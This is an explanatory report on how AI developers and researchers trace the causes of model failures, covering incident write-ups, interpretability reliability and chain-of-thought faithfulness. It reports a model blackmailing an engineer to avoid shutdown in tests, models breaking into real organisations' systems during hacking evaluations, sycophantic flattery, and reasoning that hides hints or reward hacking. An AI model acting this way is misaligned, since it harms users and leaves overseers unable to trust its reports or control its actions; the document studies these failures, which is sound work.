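OpenAI had a similar episode with Codex, its coding agent, and published an account that identifies no main cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week proposing causes and testing them one at a time. The team ruled out two months of prompt changes and the web search option. It also found that the software had begun to add two extra line breaks to each request, but concluded that they made no difference.

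The team found some smaller faults. Older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. Answers got worse the more often the program had summarised a long conversation to save space. A bug in token selection, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Tibo believes a combination of shifts over time caused the rest of the complaints, but the team did not test this.

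Fitch, an outside developer, later found a fault that the search had missed. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* recounts that versions released from 1 October 2025 deleted certain settings before running a user's programs. On some machines, programs use those settings to find fast mathematical libraries. Without them, calculations fell back on slow routines without warning. One test calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it. Fitch reported the fault, with instructions for reproducing it, on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

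OpenAI's tests in October had compared versions from before and after the harmful change, but they probably missed the fault because the test machines didn't depend on the deleted settings. The Claude Code fault was similarly hard to catch because it appeared only under conditions that the company's own staff rarely met. Fitch could find the Codex fault without OpenAI's help because the part of Codex that runs on a user's computer is public code. The fault affected only some machines, so it can't explain the autumn's complaints in general.

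### When the cause is in training

An engineer can test whether a faulty line of code caused a problem by running the same checkpoint with and without it and comparing the answers. If the suspected cause is in the training, the equivalent test is to train several models with it and several without. Companies rarely report doing this for a large model.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but it described no test of that cause. The programmer Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" and compared OpenAI's longer follow-up to a good report on a service outage.

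The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that guide reinforcement learning. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably increased the flattery further because people sometimes prefer agreement.

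The flattery appeared with the update and stopped after the rollback to the old version, so something in the update caused it. But the rollback tested the update as a whole, so it can't show which change was responsible. Three changes can be combined in eight ways, and a developer would have to train each combination with several seeds to separate their effects.

OpenAI may have had an easier option. It says it usually tests adjustments separately before combining them, so it may still have had versions with only one change each. If so, it could have scored them for flattery, but it doesn't report any such scores. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for flattery, so those results are weak evidence of whether one change would have been enough to cause it.

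OpenAI's existing tests gave misleadingly good results. The new model did well in the standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI investigated a less serious problem more thoroughly. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

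The investigators then compared answers the model had given to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The score meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Training applied this score only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from answers given under the Nerdy instructions to other answers, and that later training on text written by the models may have reinforced it.

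These are observations rather than interventions. An answer with a goblin in it may also be more playful in other ways, and the score may have favoured the playfulness rather than the goblin itself. The investigators could have tested this without retraining by replacing only the creature with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again. OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

If the explanation is right, models trained without the Nerdy score should mention fewer goblins. OpenAI removed the score and also filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor, although it never had the Nerdy option. In Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt, which suppresses the habit but doesn't test where it came from. OpenAI gave no results from a model trained after the score was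 removed and the data filtered. Even if such a model mentions fewer goblins, OpenAI won't know which of the two changes worked.

### Cures as evidence for a cause

A more worrying behaviour appeared in fictional tests, where Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic considered three possible causes, and inferred the cause from what stopped the behaviour. Training meant to shape the model's behaviour might have encouraged blackmail by mistake, the behaviour might have spread from other kinds of training, or safety training might have covered too few situations in which the model uses tools. In the last case, the model would have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from stories about rogue AI.

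They mostly blame the gap in safety training. When they trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave and on stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related test, a model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was playing a character from a story. Behaviour also kept improving during reinforcement learning, which counts against the other two causes.

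The inference is reasonable but indirect, because a fix can work without addressing the original cause, as aspirin does for a headache. A developer would have to pretrain a model without the stories to test their role directly. Kutasov and colleagues instead changed what came after pretraining, which costs far less.

### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In the most instructive case, Anthropic tested its own published explanation and then withdrew it. In July 2026, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In their written reasoning, the models often called the internet a simulation. Anthropic took this at face value and suggested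 that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated.

Six weeks later, Anthropic conceded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had said. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, from chosen points in its record after editing the evidence it received. At one decision point, when the evidence included signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. If the stated belief had driven the behaviour, changing it should have changed what the model did.

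The belief may still have mattered somewhat. When the researchers inserted a plain statement that the host was on the live internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company. Further evidence of this barely changed how often the model accessed the company's systems (69% of runs before, 67% after), but a notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%. Anthropic warns that edited records can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions, but the method lets researchers test what a trained-in habit responds to without retraining the model.

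Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, but it tested one possible cause. The model's final training had left out some exercises that reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible. Anthropic later took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of these exercises. An AI grader rated the tendency in simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The average was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the version trained on the broader set.

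Branching from a saved checkpoint is the closest any of these companies came to switching a cause in training off and on, and it doesn't require a full retraining. But Anthropic gives results for only one new branch, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain part of the difference. The branch also included a wider range of exercises than the ones Anthropic had left out. Such exercises therefore probably help, but the result doesn't show how much harm the omission did.

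In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are newer models. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement, but a model that notices it is being tested may behave better for that reason alone. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disagree about which explanation is correct.

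### What companies leave out

Companies choose which failures to write about, and solved problems make better stories than unsolved ones. Anthropic says in its report on the three server faults that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. Its status notice of 27 November, *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), is more typical. In it, the company announced that engineers had identified the cause of a rise in errors and, six minutes later, that they had deployed a fix, without saying what the cause was.

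Companies sometimes publish investigations that found no main cause, as the Codex and Mythos 5 accounts show. But outsiders can't count the unpublished investigations. So the published cases can show that a method of finding causes has worked, but not how often companies find the cause when something goes wrong.

Outsiders also can't rerun most of the tests, so they depend on the company's account of what it did, and the company has a commercial interest in how that account makes it look. Anthropic published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, so others can at least check how the company interpreted the model's reasoning.

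Independent reviewers have had limited access too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. In October 2026, however, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would get the same kind of access to internal systems as employees. Anthropic had also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the hacking incidents, initially for eight weeks, using transcripts from outside the period in question and interviews with staff who are free to share confidential information. A reviewer with this access could look for failures that the company had not chosen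 to publish.

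## Whether two analysts reach the same explanation

Each of those company accounts comes from a single investigation, so we can't tell whether a second team with the same evidence would have named the same cause. Suppose two engineers have the checkpoint behind the shop's chatbot, and each uses a standard method to explain why it quoted $120. Researchers have proved that with some popular methods, the engineers could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. More recently, other researchers have repeated one analysis thousands of times with different settings to see how often the conclusion changes.

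### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Many explanations are feature attributions, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. In the example of the wrong refund, an attribution might give the outdated policy page a high score and the customer's greeting a low one.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting some of the words, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as its scores. Two engineers may get different scores from the same model because LIME chooses the alterations at random, or because the engineers measure resemblance differently.

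Shapley values come from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from a baseline input, such as a blank one, and switches the features to their real values one by one. Each feature gets credit for how much the output changes when its turn comes. That change can depend on which features have already switched, so the Shapley value of feature i is its average credit over all possible orders:

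φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in S, n is the total number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their real values. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so software usually estimates Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly. SHAP is the best-known family of methods for estimating them.

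The AND function outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Starting from a baseline of (0, 0) and moving to the input (1, 1), switching the first input leaves the output at 0, and then switching the second raises it to 1, so the second input gets all the credit. In the opposite order, the first input gets all the credit. Each input's Shapley value is the average over the two orders, (0 + 1)/2, or one half.

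An OR function, whose output is 1 if at least one input is 1, gives the same scores. The input that switches first now gets all the credit, but the average is again one half each. Suppose the chatbot's error involves both the old policy page and a misleading product label. Deleting the page fixes the error if both are needed to cause it, but not if either is enough. Two engineers who correctly calculate one half for each could still disagree about whether to delete the page, because the scores are the same in both cases.

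### An impossibility theorem

These two functions get different attributions if the baseline is an average over all four possible input combinations. Each input then gets 3/8 for AND and 1/8 for OR. But changing the baseline doesn't solve the problem in general, as Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. It is linear if adding two models' outputs also adds their scores. Shapley values have both properties, as does integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

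The theorem also has two conditions. The first is that the possible models must be varied enough that two of them can behave identically near the input and differently further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition. The second is that the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the engineer wants to know about.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose two models rate refund requests by the number of days since purchase, and both give a rating of 0 at the baseline, day 0. In model A, the rating rises by 0.1 a day and reaches 2 on day 20. In model B, it rises to 3 by day 10, then falls by 0.1 a day, also reaching 2 on day 20. Any complete method must give the feature a score of 2 in both models, yet waiting one more day raises the rating in A and lowers it in B.

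An engineer who sees only the score has to treat the two models alike. If the engineer answers "raises" with probability p, the answer is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that pairs like this exist for every complete and linear method that meets the conditions. A user who wants to know how a model responds to a change, or whether it relies on an irrelevant feature, may therefore do no better with the attribution than by guessing.

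This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often real models form such pairs. The problem also doesn't arise in a linear model, where the slope is the same everywhere, so the score at one point reveals how the output responds to changes. The gradient, which is the slope at the input, correctly predicts the effect of a tiny change, though perhaps not of a large one. The simplest way to find the effect of a change is to make it, for example by changing day 20 to day 21, and run the model again. An engineer with a specific question can often answer it with a few such runs, without using an attribution.

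Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a related result about retrained models and checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, one training run may rely mostly on the first and the next run mostly on the second. A ranking of the features that is true to each model must then change between runs, unless ties are allowed. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The averages describe what the training recipe tends to produce, but the shop's engineers need to explain the one model that quoted $120.

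### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Attributions use only a model's inputs and outputs, or its gradients. Engineers with access to the weights can also look for a circuit, a subset of the network's internal connections that carries out the behaviour. The weights give them much more evidence, but that evidence may still fit more than one explanation.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "at least one input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A full explanation has to include which algorithm the network uses and where each step happens.

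The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activity, and found about 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all. They also started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when someone changed the neurons' values. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

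Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms, or different places for the same algorithm. By that definition, most of these explanations are incompatible. The total overstates the number of truly different explanations, because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. It is better evidence that the usual criteria fail to pick out one explanation. Preferring the simplest circuit also left more than one candidate.

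Larger networks had more rival explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four. A language model learns a huge number of tasks, so it might have fewer rival explanations than these toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem of rival explanations could disappear in large models, but say that someone would have to show why.

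Differences between two analysts' explanations may matter for some purposes but not others. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. An engineer could likewise accept any explanation that predicts a chatbot's answers and helps to control them. But two explanations can give the same prediction for every input and still imply changing different connections, and an engineer who wants to repair the network needs to know which connection to change.

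### Findings in a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

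*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Méloux and others, collects similar results from AI research. Feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In the paper's own example, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained copy of the language model BERT. Many measurements of its internal activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity predicted this better than chance.

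Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The classifier's result is harder to dismiss, because even a random network responds differently to "excellent" and "dreadful", and the classifier can learn which responses go with good reviews. The information comes from the text, and the network hasn't learned to do anything with it.

The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

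- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the seed, the sample of data or the settings, or the analyst made many comparisons without a correction.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, as when an analyst describes a sharply curved function with a straight line.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the XOR network.
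- **A mismatch between the measurement and the claim.** The analyst shows that a classifier can read sentiment from the network's activity, then claims that the network uses sentiment.

Attributions can also have the last problem. Suppose a model measures a signal by subtracting a reading of background noise. The noise has no statistical link to what the model predicts, but SHAP and LIME still give it a score, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization*. From that score, one analyst could correctly conclude that the model uses the noise reading, while another could wrongly conclude that the reading is related to the outcome.

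Running the same method on a randomised copy of the network catches many of these mistakes, because a finding that also appears there can't be about what the network learned. This check doesn't solve non-identifiability, which the paper considers the deeper problem and traces to two sources. Sometimes there are too few observations to choose between explanations, and the analyst can allow fewer kinds of explanation. In other cases, the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour. If two pathways can each produce "$120", an engineer who disables them one at a time will see no change and may conclude that neither matters. The engineer has to disable both at once to see their effect.

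### How often the claim changes

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often competent analysts would disagree about a real language model. The model was GPT-2 small, an early language model that interpretability researchers often study. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

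The software estimates how much each of the model's 32,491 connections matters to the answer and keeps the most important ones, which form the circuit. An analyst chooses how to score the connections, what to put in place of a removed one, how to measure the circuit's success and how strict to make the cutoff. The wording and the random sample of prompts can also vary. Mahale took every option from published software and committed to an analysis plan before running the main experiment. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit and the rest produced none that met the cutoff.

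A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim, of a kind that a company might include in the documents the EU requires for high-risk AI systems. The claim stated whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers of the network, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two analyses chosen at random lead to different claims:

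F = 1 − Σ n(c) × (n(c) − 1) / ( N × (N − 1) )

Here n(c) is the number of analyses that led to claim c, N is the number of analyses, and the sum runs over all claims. If six of ten analysts say "early" and four say "late", the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. Nine different claims appeared, so the highest possible rate was about 89%. The most common claim, made in 41.1% of the analyses, was a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, made in 28.5%, was a sparse circuit in the late layers.

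Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, since an analyst who keeps ten connections will describe them differently from one who keeps 10,000. When the claim named only the layers and left out size, the flip rate was 57.3%. When Mahale also compared only circuits of equal size, it fell to 27.1%, which is the better estimate of how often analysts would disagree about where the behaviour is located. However, this figure averages very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections touched so much of the network that they all led to the same claim. For smaller circuits of equal size, the flip rate for the full claim was between 34% and 58%.

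Agreeing on one setting in advance would help only a little. Fixing the measure of success, the most influential setting, lowered the overall rate of disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%. Changing the random sample of prompts made almost no difference.

Discovered circuits are still more consistent than random ones of equal size. The full claim flipped for 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits and 42.3% of pairs of random ones. Without the adjustment for size, the random circuits look more consistent, but only because large random circuits touch every part of the model and so always lead to the same claim.

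This is one author's study of one small model and one task. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and one measure of success accounts for 52% of the remaining analyses instead of the planned 25%. Mahale also counts every combination equally, but real analysts would probably stay close to the software's default settings. Two of them might therefore agree more often than the analyses in this study did. Mahale had planned to repeat the study on a second small model but had not done so when the paper came out in August 2026.

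### Where the variation comes from

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first released in October 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard looked for the sources of this variation. They first measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on the answer, one input at a time. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. Most circuit software uses an approximation because exact measurement is slow, and with the approximation the standard deviation was often larger than the average. The software then applies a cutoff, so a slight difference in a connection's score can determine whether that connection is included in the circuit.

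To compare circuits, they used the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

They drew 100 new samples from the same data, with some examples repeated and others left out, and searched for a circuit using each sample. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the index was 0.56, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Circuits were more stable when the prompts were reworded, with an index of 0.80. Circuits in two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 were less stable than those in GPT-2 small. Stability may therefore be worse in larger models, but this comparison covers only two sizes.

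Changing the settings had a bigger effect, as in Mahale's experiment. In one Llama model, some changes produced circuits whose overlap with the typical circuit was below 0.1. When the task was to name a later year than the one in the prompt, six of seven set-ups gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on about 20% of examples, but their overlap with the typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. On the other two tasks, the circuits were poor explanations under all the settings, disagreeing with the full model on 69% to 82% of examples.

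Some of the variation in unstable circuits might disappear with more data or a better approximation, so instability doesn't prove that the evidence fits several explanations equally well. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling is above 0.8.

### Features that change with the seed

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each active only rarely. An engineer might use one to look for separate features for refunds and outdated policies. The features can depend on the random seed used to train the autoencoder, so two engineers who study the same checkpoint with different seeds can find different features.

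*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, January 2025) reported that autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activity, but that no one should treat them as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

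Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues replied in June 2026 with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for which they trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activity, and they counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run's autoencoder had a feature pointing in a similar direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features appeared in nearly every run, and about a tenth in almost none. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30%, because the model was different and the autoencoders had an eighth as many features.

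Gerasimov and colleagues then deleted some features and fed the autoencoder's version of the activity back into GPT-2. Deleting unstable features made the model's predictions only slightly worse, even though the researchers deleted four times as many of them to make up for how rarely they are active. Deleting far fewer stable features made the predictions much worse. Automatic descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings.

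Although the unstable features differed between runs, the space they covered in one run closely matched the space they covered in another. Similarly, one person might describe positions on a floor by distance along two walls and another by distance along the two diagonals, using different directions to cover the same floor. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, where the autoencoders found the right plane but not the individual features that the researchers had placed in it. This shows that the mechanism can cause the instability, though it may not account for every unstable feature in a real model.

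They also ran a dead-salmon test by training autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2. The stable features nearly disappeared, but the automatic descriptions could still get high scores. Checking whether a feature reappears therefore catches a fault that an analyst could miss by relying on a plausible description.

An engineer could train several sparse autoencoders and rely on the features that recur. That would be sensible for studying the model's general behaviour, but a feature that appears in only some of them and hardly matters on ordinary text might still matter for one rare error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also lists instability across random seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

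### Could different circuits describe one mechanism?

A high flip rate may be harmless if the two circuits are different descriptions of the same mechanism. Whether they are depends on what counts as "the same". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests that circuits in different models could match in what they do, where they are, when they form in training, how they connect to other parts, or their geometry. In retrained models, Trott found that components that attend to the previous token formed at about the same point in training but in less consistent positions. Mahale's claims are about position and size, so those claims could differ even if the circuits did the same thing.

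Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for the defence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied copying, in which a model that has seen "A B C D" and later sees "A B C" has to produce "D". They ran the same circuit-finding program on common tokens, rarer tokens and a mixture, and obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for different kinds of token had different connections, and those for rarer tokens were larger. An analyst could easily have concluded that the models use a special mechanism to copy rarer tokens.

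Further tests found no reliable sign of a separate mechanism for rare tokens. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activity between runs on common and rare tokens without disrupting the copying. They think the circuits differ because the program removes connections one at a time. If two connections can do the same job, it can drop either, and a slight difference in the data determines which.

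To check that their method could detect a difference, the researchers also trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. After they confirmed that the two rules used different parts of six of these networks, the method detected the difference. The findings still cover only simple tasks, mainly copying, and the method could have missed very small differences or differences at a finer level than connections between components.

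Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits overstates their accuracy. If a component starts any connection in the circuit, the test keeps all of that component's outgoing connections, even those the program had rejected. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two analysts who test different circuits this way might both report success because each has put back much of the original network.

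Mahale tested the defence on the GPT-2 circuits by checking whether pairs of them got the same examples right. The pairs agreed on 60% of examples, but chance alone would produce nearly all of that agreement (Cohen's kappa was 0.015). Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

That conclusion is sound for many of the circuits, but it doesn't show that the model has several mechanisms. The smallest circuits chose the right name only about half the time, which is chance level with two names, so they disagree because they barely do the task. The largest were right about 95% of the time. Two circuits with that accuracy would agree on about 90% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated, and kappa would still be close to zero. A shared mechanism could produce that pattern if each circuit failed on different borderline cases.

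Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the program and its settings and changed the tokens, while Mahale kept the task and changed the settings. So the defence holds for copying circuits found with the same program and settings, but nobody has shown that it holds when analysts choose their own settings. The set-ups that did equally well at naming a later year are consistent with the defence, but Méloux and colleagues didn't test whether one circuit's parts could replace another's. Equal performance isn't enough, because the XOR network's 85 circuits all gave the right answers and still allowed different algorithms.

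If the shop's two engineers identify different circuits for the wrong refund, each can run the other's circuit on their own test orders, keeping only the connections in that circuit. They can also check whether the connections common to both circuits are enough to produce the error. If so, they can report those connections and drop the rest. If each circuit works only on the test orders of the engineer who found it, the engineers may have found two causes, or two circuits that fit little beyond their own test data.

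## Explanations tested against a known cause

Two engineers can agree on a cause and both be wrong. A harder test is to plant a cause, such as the outdated policy page, confirm that it makes wrong refunds more common, and see whether a colleague who doesn't know about it finds it.

### Heat maps and random weights

Researchers first ran tests of this kind on image classifiers. A heat map is a feature attribution for pictures that colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps by removing the cause instead of planting one. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either in all the layers or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps from before and after. As in the dead-salmon tests, an explanation of what a network has learned should change when its weights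 are randomised. In a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation.

Some maps barely changed. A later review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative contributions as it traces a decision back to the pixels, and its maps tend to look like outlines of the objects in the picture. A simple edge-detection program could draw a similar outline of a bird without access to the network, even though the outline looks like a convincing explanation for the answer "bird".

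*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's outcome depends on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond most strongly to that object, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the weights. The researchers built pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. With these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed from those of a random network. The plain gradient did the same, so this test gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

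The revised test is closer to the engineer's problem because the training task determines which object matters. It's still an easy case, since the person looking at the map knows there are two candidates. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and other colleagues trained classifiers to rely on an artificial cue and tested whether explanations would expose it to a user who didn't suspect it. The methods they tried were ineffective, especially for cues that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attributions also pointed to a cue in models that didn't use it.

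This is a serious failure, because people most need an explanation method when they don't already suspect the cause. An engineer who suspects the policy page can simply delete it and count the errors.

### Hints in the prompt

With a language model, the experimenter can add the cause to the prompt and remove it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) began this line of work with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models either worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A) or a remark that suggested an answer. The models' answers shifted towards the option the prompt favoured, but their step-by-step reasoning rarely mentioned the pattern or the remark, just as no shopper mentioned the position of the stockings.

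Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to, but developers have since trained models to reason at length before every answer. Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily a thorough one. Anthropic also found that when reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for a higher score, its reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

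*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints towards a wrong answer. One hint, for example, was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B, and another was that the model itself had chosen B in an earlier conversation. After hints given in words, models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and was almost unrelated to their size.

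These figures look much better than Anthropic's, but they depend heavily on the judge. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young had the same cases marked in other ways. A keyword search alone gave an overall rate of 74.4%. Combining it with a vote of three language models on the cases where the search found nothing gave 82.6%. The table shows how far the judge and this combined method disagree about particular models.

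| Model | Hint acknowledged, according to keywords and a vote | According to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. The methods disagreed most over the professor's hint. The combined method counted 97.3% of those cases as acknowledged and Sonnet only 53.9%, because a keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Sonnet had to judge whether the answer depended on what the professor believed. A mention is enough for someone who only wants an alert when a suspicious hint turns up, but the shop's engineer wants to know what caused the answer, which requires the stricter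 standard.

DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both experiments, and its rate was 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three possible reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, a different judging standard, and changes to the model offered under the same name on OpenRouter, where Young accessed it. These numbers therefore can't show whether models disclose more than they did in 2025.

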